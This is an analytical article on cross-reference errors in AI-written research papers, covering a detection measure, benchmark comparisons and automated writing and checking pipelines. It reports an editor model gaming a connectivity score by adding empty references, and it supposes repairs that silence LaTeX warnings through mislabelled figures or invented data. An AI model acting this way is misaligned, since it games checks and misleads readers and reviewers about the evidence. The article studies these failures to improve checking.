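*Science or Slop?* also uses papers from FARS in its benchmark, which measures how well the parts of a paper are connected. Oh and colleagues took 143 papers from FARS and all 247 submissions to Agents4Science 2025, a conference for papers written mainly by AI. They matched each one with a human-written paper accepted by a leading venue, of the same type and on the same research problem where possible. To make sure the matching papers were human-written, they used only papers from 2024 or earlier, or later ones that a commercial detector rated as at most 5% AI-written.

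Their most effective measure needs no language model. It treats every section in the body of the paper as an object, along with every labelled figure, table, equation, algorithm and theorem. For each object $o$, $R(o)$ is the set of other sections that point to it. An object counts as unused if this set is empty:

$$h(o) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } R(o) = \emptyset, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

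The score of a paper $p$ is the share of its objects that are unused. If $U(p)$ is the set of all its objects, then

$$s(p) = \frac{1}{|U(p)|} \sum_{o \in U(p)} h(o).$$

The next table applies this to a possible version of the running example, with six sections, three figures and one equation.

| Object | Where the paper points to it | $h(o)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1, Introduction | Nowhere | 1 |
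| Section 2, Background | Nowhere | 1 |
| Section 3, Method | Section 5 | 0 |
| Section 4, Setup | Nowhere | 1 |
| Section 5, Experiments | Only the roadmap in Section 1 | 1 |
| Section 6, Conclusion | Nowhere | 1 |
| Figure 1, in Section 2 | Only Section 2 | 1 |
| Figure 2, in Section 3 | Only Section 3 | 1 |
| Figure 3, in Section 5 | Section 6 | 0 |
| Equation 1, in Section 3 | Section 5 | 0 |

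Seven of the ten objects are unused, so the score is 0.7. Figure 2 counts as unused even though the text beside it discusses it, because only references from other sections count. Oh and colleagues record roadmaps and pointers to the appendix separately, so "Section 5 reports the experiments" in the introduction doesn't make Section 5 count as used.

The AI-generated paper had the higher score in 90.5% of the pairs. Binoculars, the best ordinary AI-text detector tested, reached 68.7%. Combining all six measures gave 85.9%, which is lower than the result for this measure alone.

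Judging a single paper is harder without a matching one to compare it with. At a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of human papers, the measure flags 65% of AI papers. Suppose a conference receives 1,000 papers, 100 of them written by AI. The measure would flag 65 of those and 45 of the 900 human papers, so humans would have written about four in ten of the flagged papers. The measure is therefore useful for comparing groups of papers but too weak to prove that AI wrote a particular one.

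### Most objects go unused in human papers too

The AI papers scored 0.201 higher on average than the human papers. Oh and colleagues report this difference in a table of distances from the human average, which readers can also use to estimate that average.

In one of their revision experiments, a model with information about which objects were unused added many pointers to them. This brought the AI papers' average to 0.660 below the human average, $H$. The averages are shares, so both the revised AI average, $H - 0.660$, and the original, $H + 0.201$, must be between 0 and 1. $H$ is therefore between 0.660 and 0.799.

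| Average share of unused objects | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written papers | 66.0% | 79.9% |
| AI-generated papers | 86.1% | 100% |

At least 66% of the objects in an average human-written paper get no reference from another section. This is not very surprising, because most equations matter only to the argument around them and few papers need to refer back to their introduction.

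The difference looks larger when measured by the share of objects that other sections use. That share is at most 34% in an average human paper and at most 14% in an average AI paper. Whatever the exact human average is, the share is at least 2.4 times as high in human papers.

Some of this difference may come from paper quality rather than AI authorship. Leading venues had accepted every human paper in the benchmark, whereas the conference rejected 199 of its 247 AI submissions. Among human papers submitted to ICLR, rejected papers also tend to have a higher combined score on the six measures than accepted ones. Comparing the AI papers with rejected human papers would show how much of the 90.5% depends on quality.

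The file formats differ too. The researchers read the human papers from their LaTeX source but had to reconstruct 229 of the conference submissions from PDFs. If the reconstruction missed some references, it made those papers look less connected than they are. When the researchers tested the reconstruction on 18 submissions that also had source files, it recovered nearly all the headings, but headings are easier to find than references inside sentences. The FARS papers don't have this problem because all 143 came with their source.

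### An unused object isn't a broken reference

The measure shows only how many references are missing, not how many of those present are broken. A paper whose sections never mention each other would get the worst possible score, 1, even though it contains no dangling or wrong references.

Wrong references barely affect the score, and some improve it. A reference to a nonexistent section doesn't change it, because that section isn't one of the paper's objects. If the conclusion has "Figure 2" where it should have "Figure 3", the measure counts Figure 2 as used. A paper with many wrong references could therefore score better than one with a few correct ones.

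The 90.5% figure is not the share of AI papers with broken references, and it doesn't show that AI papers have more broken references than human papers. They may have fewer because they contain fewer references. A fair comparison would need the number of errors per reference as well as per paper.

Samsonau (2026) describes *sciwrite-lint*, a program that checks scientific papers before submission. It has separate rules for dangling references, where a `\ref` has no matching `\label`, and for figures whose label no `\ref` uses. A third rule reports citations with no entry in the bibliography. All three rules compare names in the source file and need no language model.

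### Has anyone counted the broken references?

No published study appears to have counted dangling references across a large set of model-written papers, although the count would be simple. Several studies have measured something similar.

The audit in *AutoResearchClaw* has the most detailed list of structural faults, but it doesn't include dangling references. *AutoResearchClaw* also ran LaTeX on ten of the papers, only once each, and seven compiled. A first pass prints question marks for every labelled reference, so this test couldn't have shown which were dangling.

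Meng and colleagues counted the citations and bibliography entries in their 75 papers but did not report a count of dangling references. AI-Researcher's papers cited an average of 19.5 different works but had only 15.8 bibliography entries, so on average at least 3.7 of the works cited per paper, or about one in five, had no entry.

That is a minimum, since some entries may have gone uncited. But a program did the counting, and it would produce the same gap if it missed part of a bibliography. In the other four systems' papers, the bibliographies averaged at least as many entries as works cited. Those papers could still have dangling citations, because a bibliography can contain uncited entries and still lack an entry for a cited work.

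A count based on finished papers would also miss errors that a system had already repaired. *PaperClaw* (2026) describes a system that searches LaTeX's log for undefined references and missing figures, and keeps revising the paper until it finds none. Its final papers should have almost no references to missing labels, however many the first draft had.

Some agents also check for missing references without a fixed procedure. In a log from *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, an agent searched the text of its finished PDF for "??" and for leftover words such as "TODO". It had also written a program to find outdated numbers, but the program looked only for digits and missed the outdated "three" in "one of the three ablated benchmarks". The agent later noticed the mistake and corrected both the sentence and the program.

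Wrong references would be much harder to count than missing ones. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) shows the difference with errors planted in real papers. In one paper, a reference to `sec:conclusions` is missing the final "s", so the PDF shows a question mark where the section number should be. In another, a sentence about a region marked "Low-Energy SNe" now points to a figure that doesn't contain that region. The second paper compiles without a warning and prints a valid figure number.

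The FARS papers would be a good place to start, since 165 of the 166 come with LaTeX source. A researcher could compile each one until its reference numbers stop changing, then count the remaining warnings about undefined references. A short program could check the typed section numbers against the headings, so nobody would have to read the papers for either step.

To find wrong references, people would have to read a large sample of sentences alongside the targets they refer to. If about one reference in 100 is broken, as in the rough estimate for published papers, a random sample of 100 references has a 37% chance of containing no errors. A sample of 1,000 would contain about ten on average.

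## Which ways of producing a document prevent broken references?

Labels solve much of the problem because the writer doesn't have to type section numbers and risk getting them wrong. But they don't ensure that the section exists, or that it contains the experiments the text says it does. Other methods deal with those failures, but each still allows some errors.

| Method | Failure it prevents | Failure it leaves |
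|---|---|---|
| Write an outline first | Guessing where a section will be | The text departs from the outline |
| Use labels instead of numbers | Numbers that go out of date | A label is missing, repeated or in the wrong place |
| Write the introduction last | Announcing sections that never appear | Forward references in other sections |
| Leave the number blank until the headings exist | Choosing the number too early | Blanks filled at the same time may not match |
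| Compile and repair | Undefined labels | References to the wrong target |
| Compare claims with the experiment records | Claims with no results behind them | Mistakes by the checker, or gaps in the records |

### Writing an outline first

A model with an outline in its context can copy a section number from it instead of guessing. *AI-Researcher* (2025) describes a system that outlines each section separately. For the methodology section, the model first writes only LaTeX headings with comments under them, then writes the subsections to fit this structure, and finally revises them using a fixed checklist.

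Sakana AI's first AI Scientist used much the same outline for every paper. According to *The AI Scientist* (2024), the model filled in a blank conference template one section at a time, with all previously written sections in its context. A fixed template makes the section numbers predictable, as long as the model doesn't add or remove a section. Under the prompts in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), a later account of the system, the model also has to write a comment before each paragraph describing what the paragraph will contain. These comments give the model a small outline within each section.

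The program also instructed the model not to mention later sections in its first draft. This rule prevents wrong forward references, but readers get no pointers to later sections unless the model adds them when it revises the draft.

The numbers in an outline are right only if the text follows the outline. If the model adds a section while writing, it has to go back and change the introduction. An outline also can't prevent errors in anything it doesn't list. In the count by Meng and colleagues, AI-Researcher's papers cited more works than their bibliographies contained, and a list of headings wouldn't have prevented that.

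### Labels and sections written in parallel

With labels, the model has to match names instead of counting sections. This is easy when one model writes the whole paper in order, because `\ref{sec:experiments}` is already in its context when it writes the heading. It is harder when several runs of a model write different sections at the same time, because the names used in one run are not in the context of the others.

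Suppose each run calls the experiments section `sec:experiments` 80% of the time and `sec:exp` otherwise. The introduction and the experiments section then use the same name with probability

$$0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68,$$

so about a third of the papers would have a dangling reference, even though both names are sensible. The opposite can also happen. If two runs each call a figure `fig:results`, LaTeX sends every reference to the second one.

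The runs therefore need a shared list of targets before they start writing. For the running example, part of it might look like this:

| Label | What the target contains | Who writes it | Where the content comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| `sec:experiments` | The experiments and their results | Run 5 | The results files |
| `fig:model` | A diagram of the method | Run 3 | `model.png` |
| `fig:error` | A line graph of error during training | Run 5 | `error-curve.png` |

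Each run may refer to any label on the list but creates only its own labels. Before joining the sections, a program checks that every label on the list is created exactly once and that no section refers to a label outside the list. Citation renumbering uses shared keys for sources in the same way.

The descriptions matter as much as the labels. If the list contained only `fig:error`, run 5 could attach that label to a bar chart of final errors when the introduction had described a curve. If run 5 can't produce the curve, it has to remove the entry, and somebody has to rewrite every sentence that refers to the figure.

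The revision procedure by Oh and colleagues gives its editor something similar. The editor changes one source file at a time but can read the others. It also gets a list of objects that no other section refers to, with each object's label, type and section.

### Writing the introduction last

If the model writes the introduction last, it can read the results and copy section numbers from the headings. Had it written the introduction first, it might have reported a 40% fall in error when the measured fall turned out to be 12%.

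*ResearchEVO* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first searches for a better algorithm by generating and testing code. It then designs further experiments and writes a paper about the best algorithm it found. It plans the paper as a hierarchical outline and writes the introduction after reading the finished sections.

ResearchEVO also checks every citation key against a database of papers it has retrieved. Zhao and colleagues report no invented citations in its two test papers, one on quantum error correction and one on neural networks for physics problems. Two papers are too few to estimate an error rate, but the check should make invented sources rare, because any key missing from the database fails.

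Writing the introduction last doesn't remove every forward reference. The method section may say "Section 5 tests this assumption" before Section 5 exists. A section number typed in the introduction can also go out of date if the model later splits or deletes a section. Also using labels prevents outdated numbers.

### Filling gaps and writing out of order

A model could also leave the number blank, write the rest of the paper, and then fill in the blank. Some models, especially those for programming, are trained to fill gaps using the text on both sides. Since the headings are already written by then, the model only has to copy the "5".

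The most common kind of diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills in some of them at each step, using the text on both sides. Many versions fill in the tokens they are most certain about first. This order suits references, because the model leaves a section number blank while the experiments could still be in Section 4, 5 or 6, and fills it in once the headings are in place.

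These models are fast because they fill in several blanks per step, but they choose each of those tokens independently of the others. Suppose a model fills in the section number and settles the position of the experiments in the same step. In the earlier example with three possible positions, the two would match only 39.5% of the time, the same as for a model that ignores its own reference. The simplest versions can't change either token afterwards, but others can turn a doubtful token back into a blank and try again.

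Length is also a problem, because diffusion models commonly write long texts in blocks, from beginning to end, and choose their own order only within a block. If the introduction and the fifth heading are in different blocks, the model has to write the number before the heading, just as a left-to-right model does. Tests of diffusion models have mostly measured speed, code and mathematics, so there is little evidence about how well they handle references across a long document. An ordinary left-to-right model that can edit its file gets much of the same benefit by revising the introduction at the end.

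### One round of compile and repair

Suppose a model has written a complete LaTeX file, and the introduction contains this sentence:

```latex
Section~\ref{sec:experiments} reports the experiments, and
Figure~\ref{fig:error} shows the error curve.
```

The experiments section exists and has its label, but the model never wrote the figure. A script compiles the file twice, so that LaTeX has had a chance to fill in the numbers, and finds this line in the log:

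```text
LaTeX Warning: Reference `fig:error' on page 1 undefined on input line 12.
```

The script gives the model the warning, the source and a list of the files in the results folder. The right repair depends on what the model finds there.

| What the model finds | Repair |
|---|---|
| A figure of the error curve with the label `fig:err` | Correct the name |
| A figure of the error curve with no label | Add the label after the caption |
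| The image or the measurements, but no figure in the source | Add the figure, with a caption and a label |
| No image and no measurements | Remove the claim |

In the last case, the model shortens the sentence to "Section~\ref{sec:experiments} reports the experiments." The script compiles the file again, finds no warning and stops.

A bad repair would make the warning disappear too. The model could put `\label{fig:error}` on a diagram in Section 3, add an empty figure with a suitable caption, or draw a curve from invented numbers. LaTeX would print a valid figure number in each case. This replaces a dangling reference, which a program can find, with a mistake that somebody has to read the paper to notice. The model therefore needs access to the results files, and its instructions should allow it to delete the claim.

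The script also has to check for warnings as well as errors. LaTeX still produces a PDF when a reference is undefined, so a script that only checks whether compilation succeeded would accept "Figure ??".

The template-based version of the AI Scientist didn't check for a `\ref` with no matching `\label`, and it didn't pass LaTeX's own warnings to the model. The journal version of *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes up to five rounds of correcting compilation errors. In practice, the program gave the model the output of ChkTeX, which looks for likely mistakes in LaTeX source but doesn't report undefined labels. The program had separate checks for citations with no bibliography entry, missing image files, repeated images and repeated section headings. PaperClaw does catch undefined references, because it keeps revising until the log shows none.

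### What AI Scientist-v2 checks

Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Scientist-v2*, replaced section-by-section writing with a single draft of the whole paper, followed by rounds of revision. In each round, the model receives its draft together with:

- the output of ChkTeX
- the names of available images that the paper doesn't use
- the names of images that the paper asks for but that don't exist
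- a report on figures that appear in both the main text and the appendix
- comments on each figure from a vision-language model, which can read images as well as text.

For the comments, the program takes a screenshot of each figure and its caption, and searches for the figure's number to find the sentences that mention it. The vision-language model describes the image and judges whether the caption and the sentences fit it. codepointer, in *[AI-Scientist-v2] Inside the Autonomous AI Scientist Featured in Nature*, a guide to the program's code, points out that the screenshots come from the finished PDF. This matters because a LaTeX file can compile without errors and still contain a figure that has nothing to do with its caption.

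This check can catch some wrong references. If the introduction reads "Figure 2 shows the error curve" but Figure 2 is a diagram of the method, the vision-language model receives the sentence and the diagram together and has a good chance of detecting the mismatch.

The check is less useful for dangling references. "Figure ??" contains no number to search for, so the sentence probably never reaches the vision-language model. The list of missing images doesn't help either, because it is based on file names, not labels. The writing model may still detect the missing label when it rereads its source. No comparable check covers references to sections or equations.

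A sentence can refer to the right figure and still be false. Yamada and colleagues submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025. One received an average score of 6.33 out of 10, enough for acceptance, and they withdrew it as planned. When they examined this paper, they found a misinterpretation of a measure of error in the caption of Figure 3. The text also made a claim that was inconsistent with Figure 5, where one of the two models clearly outperformed the other. The two workshop reviews they published mention neither mistake.

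These three papers can't show how often the system breaks references, because it wrote several complete papers for each idea and the researchers submitted only the best one. Lu and colleagues list correct formatting among the selection criteria. They also name duplicated figures and inaccurate citations as common failures, even though the program checks for duplicates and prompts the model to remove them.

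### Adding references to fix a score

All these checks look for references that are present but broken. Oh and colleagues tried to repair the opposite fault, sections and figures that the rest of the paper never uses. They had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, revise the AI-generated papers in their benchmark for three rounds, and repeated this with different instructions and tools. They measured how far the average share of unused objects was from the average in the matching human papers. A positive distance means that the AI papers left more objects unused.

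| What the editor received | Distance from the human average |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the original papers) | +0.201 |
| A general request to improve the paper | +0.193 |
| The same request, with tools for searching and editing files | +0.180 |
| A general review of the paper by another model | +0.141 |
| A list of detected defects, with advice on fixing them | −0.660 |
| A similar list, with a review of each change against the experiment records | +0.078 |

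General requests barely changed the score, but the list of defects changed it so much that the revised papers ended up much further from the human average than the originals.

One paper in the benchmark presents a method for generating text faster. Its original conclusion gives the speedup and calls the method robust, without pointing to any evidence. After receiving the list of defects, the editor added references to the related work, method and experiments sections, three tables and two figures. Most of these references point readers to the evidence without explaining what it shows or why it supports the claim.

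The same trick works on the running example, where seven of the paper's ten objects were unused, for a score of 0.7. Suppose the model adds this sentence to the conclusion: "This paper has introduced the problem (Section 1), reviewed earlier work (Section 2, Figure 1), illustrated the method (Figure 2), described the setup (Section 4) and reported the experiments (Section 5)." Six more objects now count as used and only the conclusion remains unused, so the score falls to 0.1. The added references are all correct, but the sentence gives readers no new information.

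The editor had neither the formula nor a target score, and its instructions told it not to add pointers that the surrounding text doesn't use. But it also had a list of up to 12 unused objects, with a note to treat any others the same way, and the easiest way to deal with a listed object is to add a reference to it.

In the full procedure, the editor may leave an object alone if only its own section needs it. The reviewing model, Claude Sonnet 5, rejects changes that the records don't support and any new reference to an object that the sentence doesn't use. The editor sees the reason for each rejection in the next round. For the paper on faster text generation, this procedure added one reference, to the table that supports the robustness claim.

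A program also compares the whole paper with the original after every round. A round fails if, for example, the revised paper has lost a reported number, dropped a cited work or gained a reference to a label that doesn't exist.

Oh and colleagues then removed parts of the procedure to see what each one did. Without the review, the revised papers were closer to the human papers, at a distance of 0.11 instead of 0.17, but 23% of rounds broke a preservation rule, compared with none under the full procedure.

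The choice of models limits what the experiment can show. A stronger editor might have followed the instruction about unnecessary pointers without a reviewer. The reviewer, Sonnet 5, was also a newer model than the editor, so some of the improvement may come from the model rather than from checking the records. Testing the same procedure with one strong model in both roles would separate the two explanations.

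### What PaperDoctor can verify

Other programs check a draft and leave the repairs to its author. *PaperDoctor* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that works in three stages, starting with the least expensive checks. The first stage looks for writing mistakes, badly displayed figures and references to papers that don't exist, and extracts the paper's claims. The second compares those claims with the code, the mathematics, earlier papers and the design of the experiments. The third reruns some of the experiments, once the author has approved the cost. For each problem it finds, the program gives the evidence and suggests a change.

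In the running example, PaperDoctor could check some statements much better than others.

| Statement | What PaperDoctor can check |
|---|---|
| "The method follows [7]" | Whether a web search finds the seventh work |
| "Figure 3 shows the error curve" | Whether the figure displays properly, and whether rerunning the code gives the reported numbers |
| "Section 5 reports the experiments" | Whether the experiments support the paper's claims, but not specifically whether they are in Section 5 |

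PaperDoctor has no separate check for section and figure references. Its writing check processes the paper one section at a time, so it may not have access to a reference's target when it checks the reference. A program like *sciwrite-lint*, which compares labels in the source file, would find dangling references with very little computation.

PaperDoctor is more useful for checking facts outside the document. One AI-written paper about protein design cited OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4.5 and dated it 2024. The reference had the right format and named a real announcement, but PaperDoctor searched the web and found that OpenAI released the model in February 2025.

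Lin and colleagues also asked 25 graduate students to judge PaperDoctor's findings on 30 of their own unfinished papers. The students agreed with 70.6% of the 1,299 findings. Experiment design drew the most findings, 539, and the students accepted 81% of them. Agreement was lowest for figures, at 42%. Lin and colleagues attribute this partly to models misreading crowded images and partly to design choices that are up to the author. The students accepted 67% of the findings PaperDoctor labelled as errors and 71% of those it labelled as warnings, so they were no more likely to agree when it was more confident.

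An author can ignore a bad suggestion, but a model in an automatic repair loop might follow it. A loop that applied every finding from PaperDoctor would make many unnecessary changes, and some could break correct references.

Rerunning experiments is the most direct way to check a reported number, but it often isn't possible. Lin and colleagues used PaperDoctor to try it on 40 papers, ten of them written by AI. For those ten, PaperDoctor planned 86 reruns but started only 18. Most of the others didn't start because the data wasn't available or the plan nearly duplicated another one that was stuck. Of the 18 that ran, 13 matched the number in the paper.
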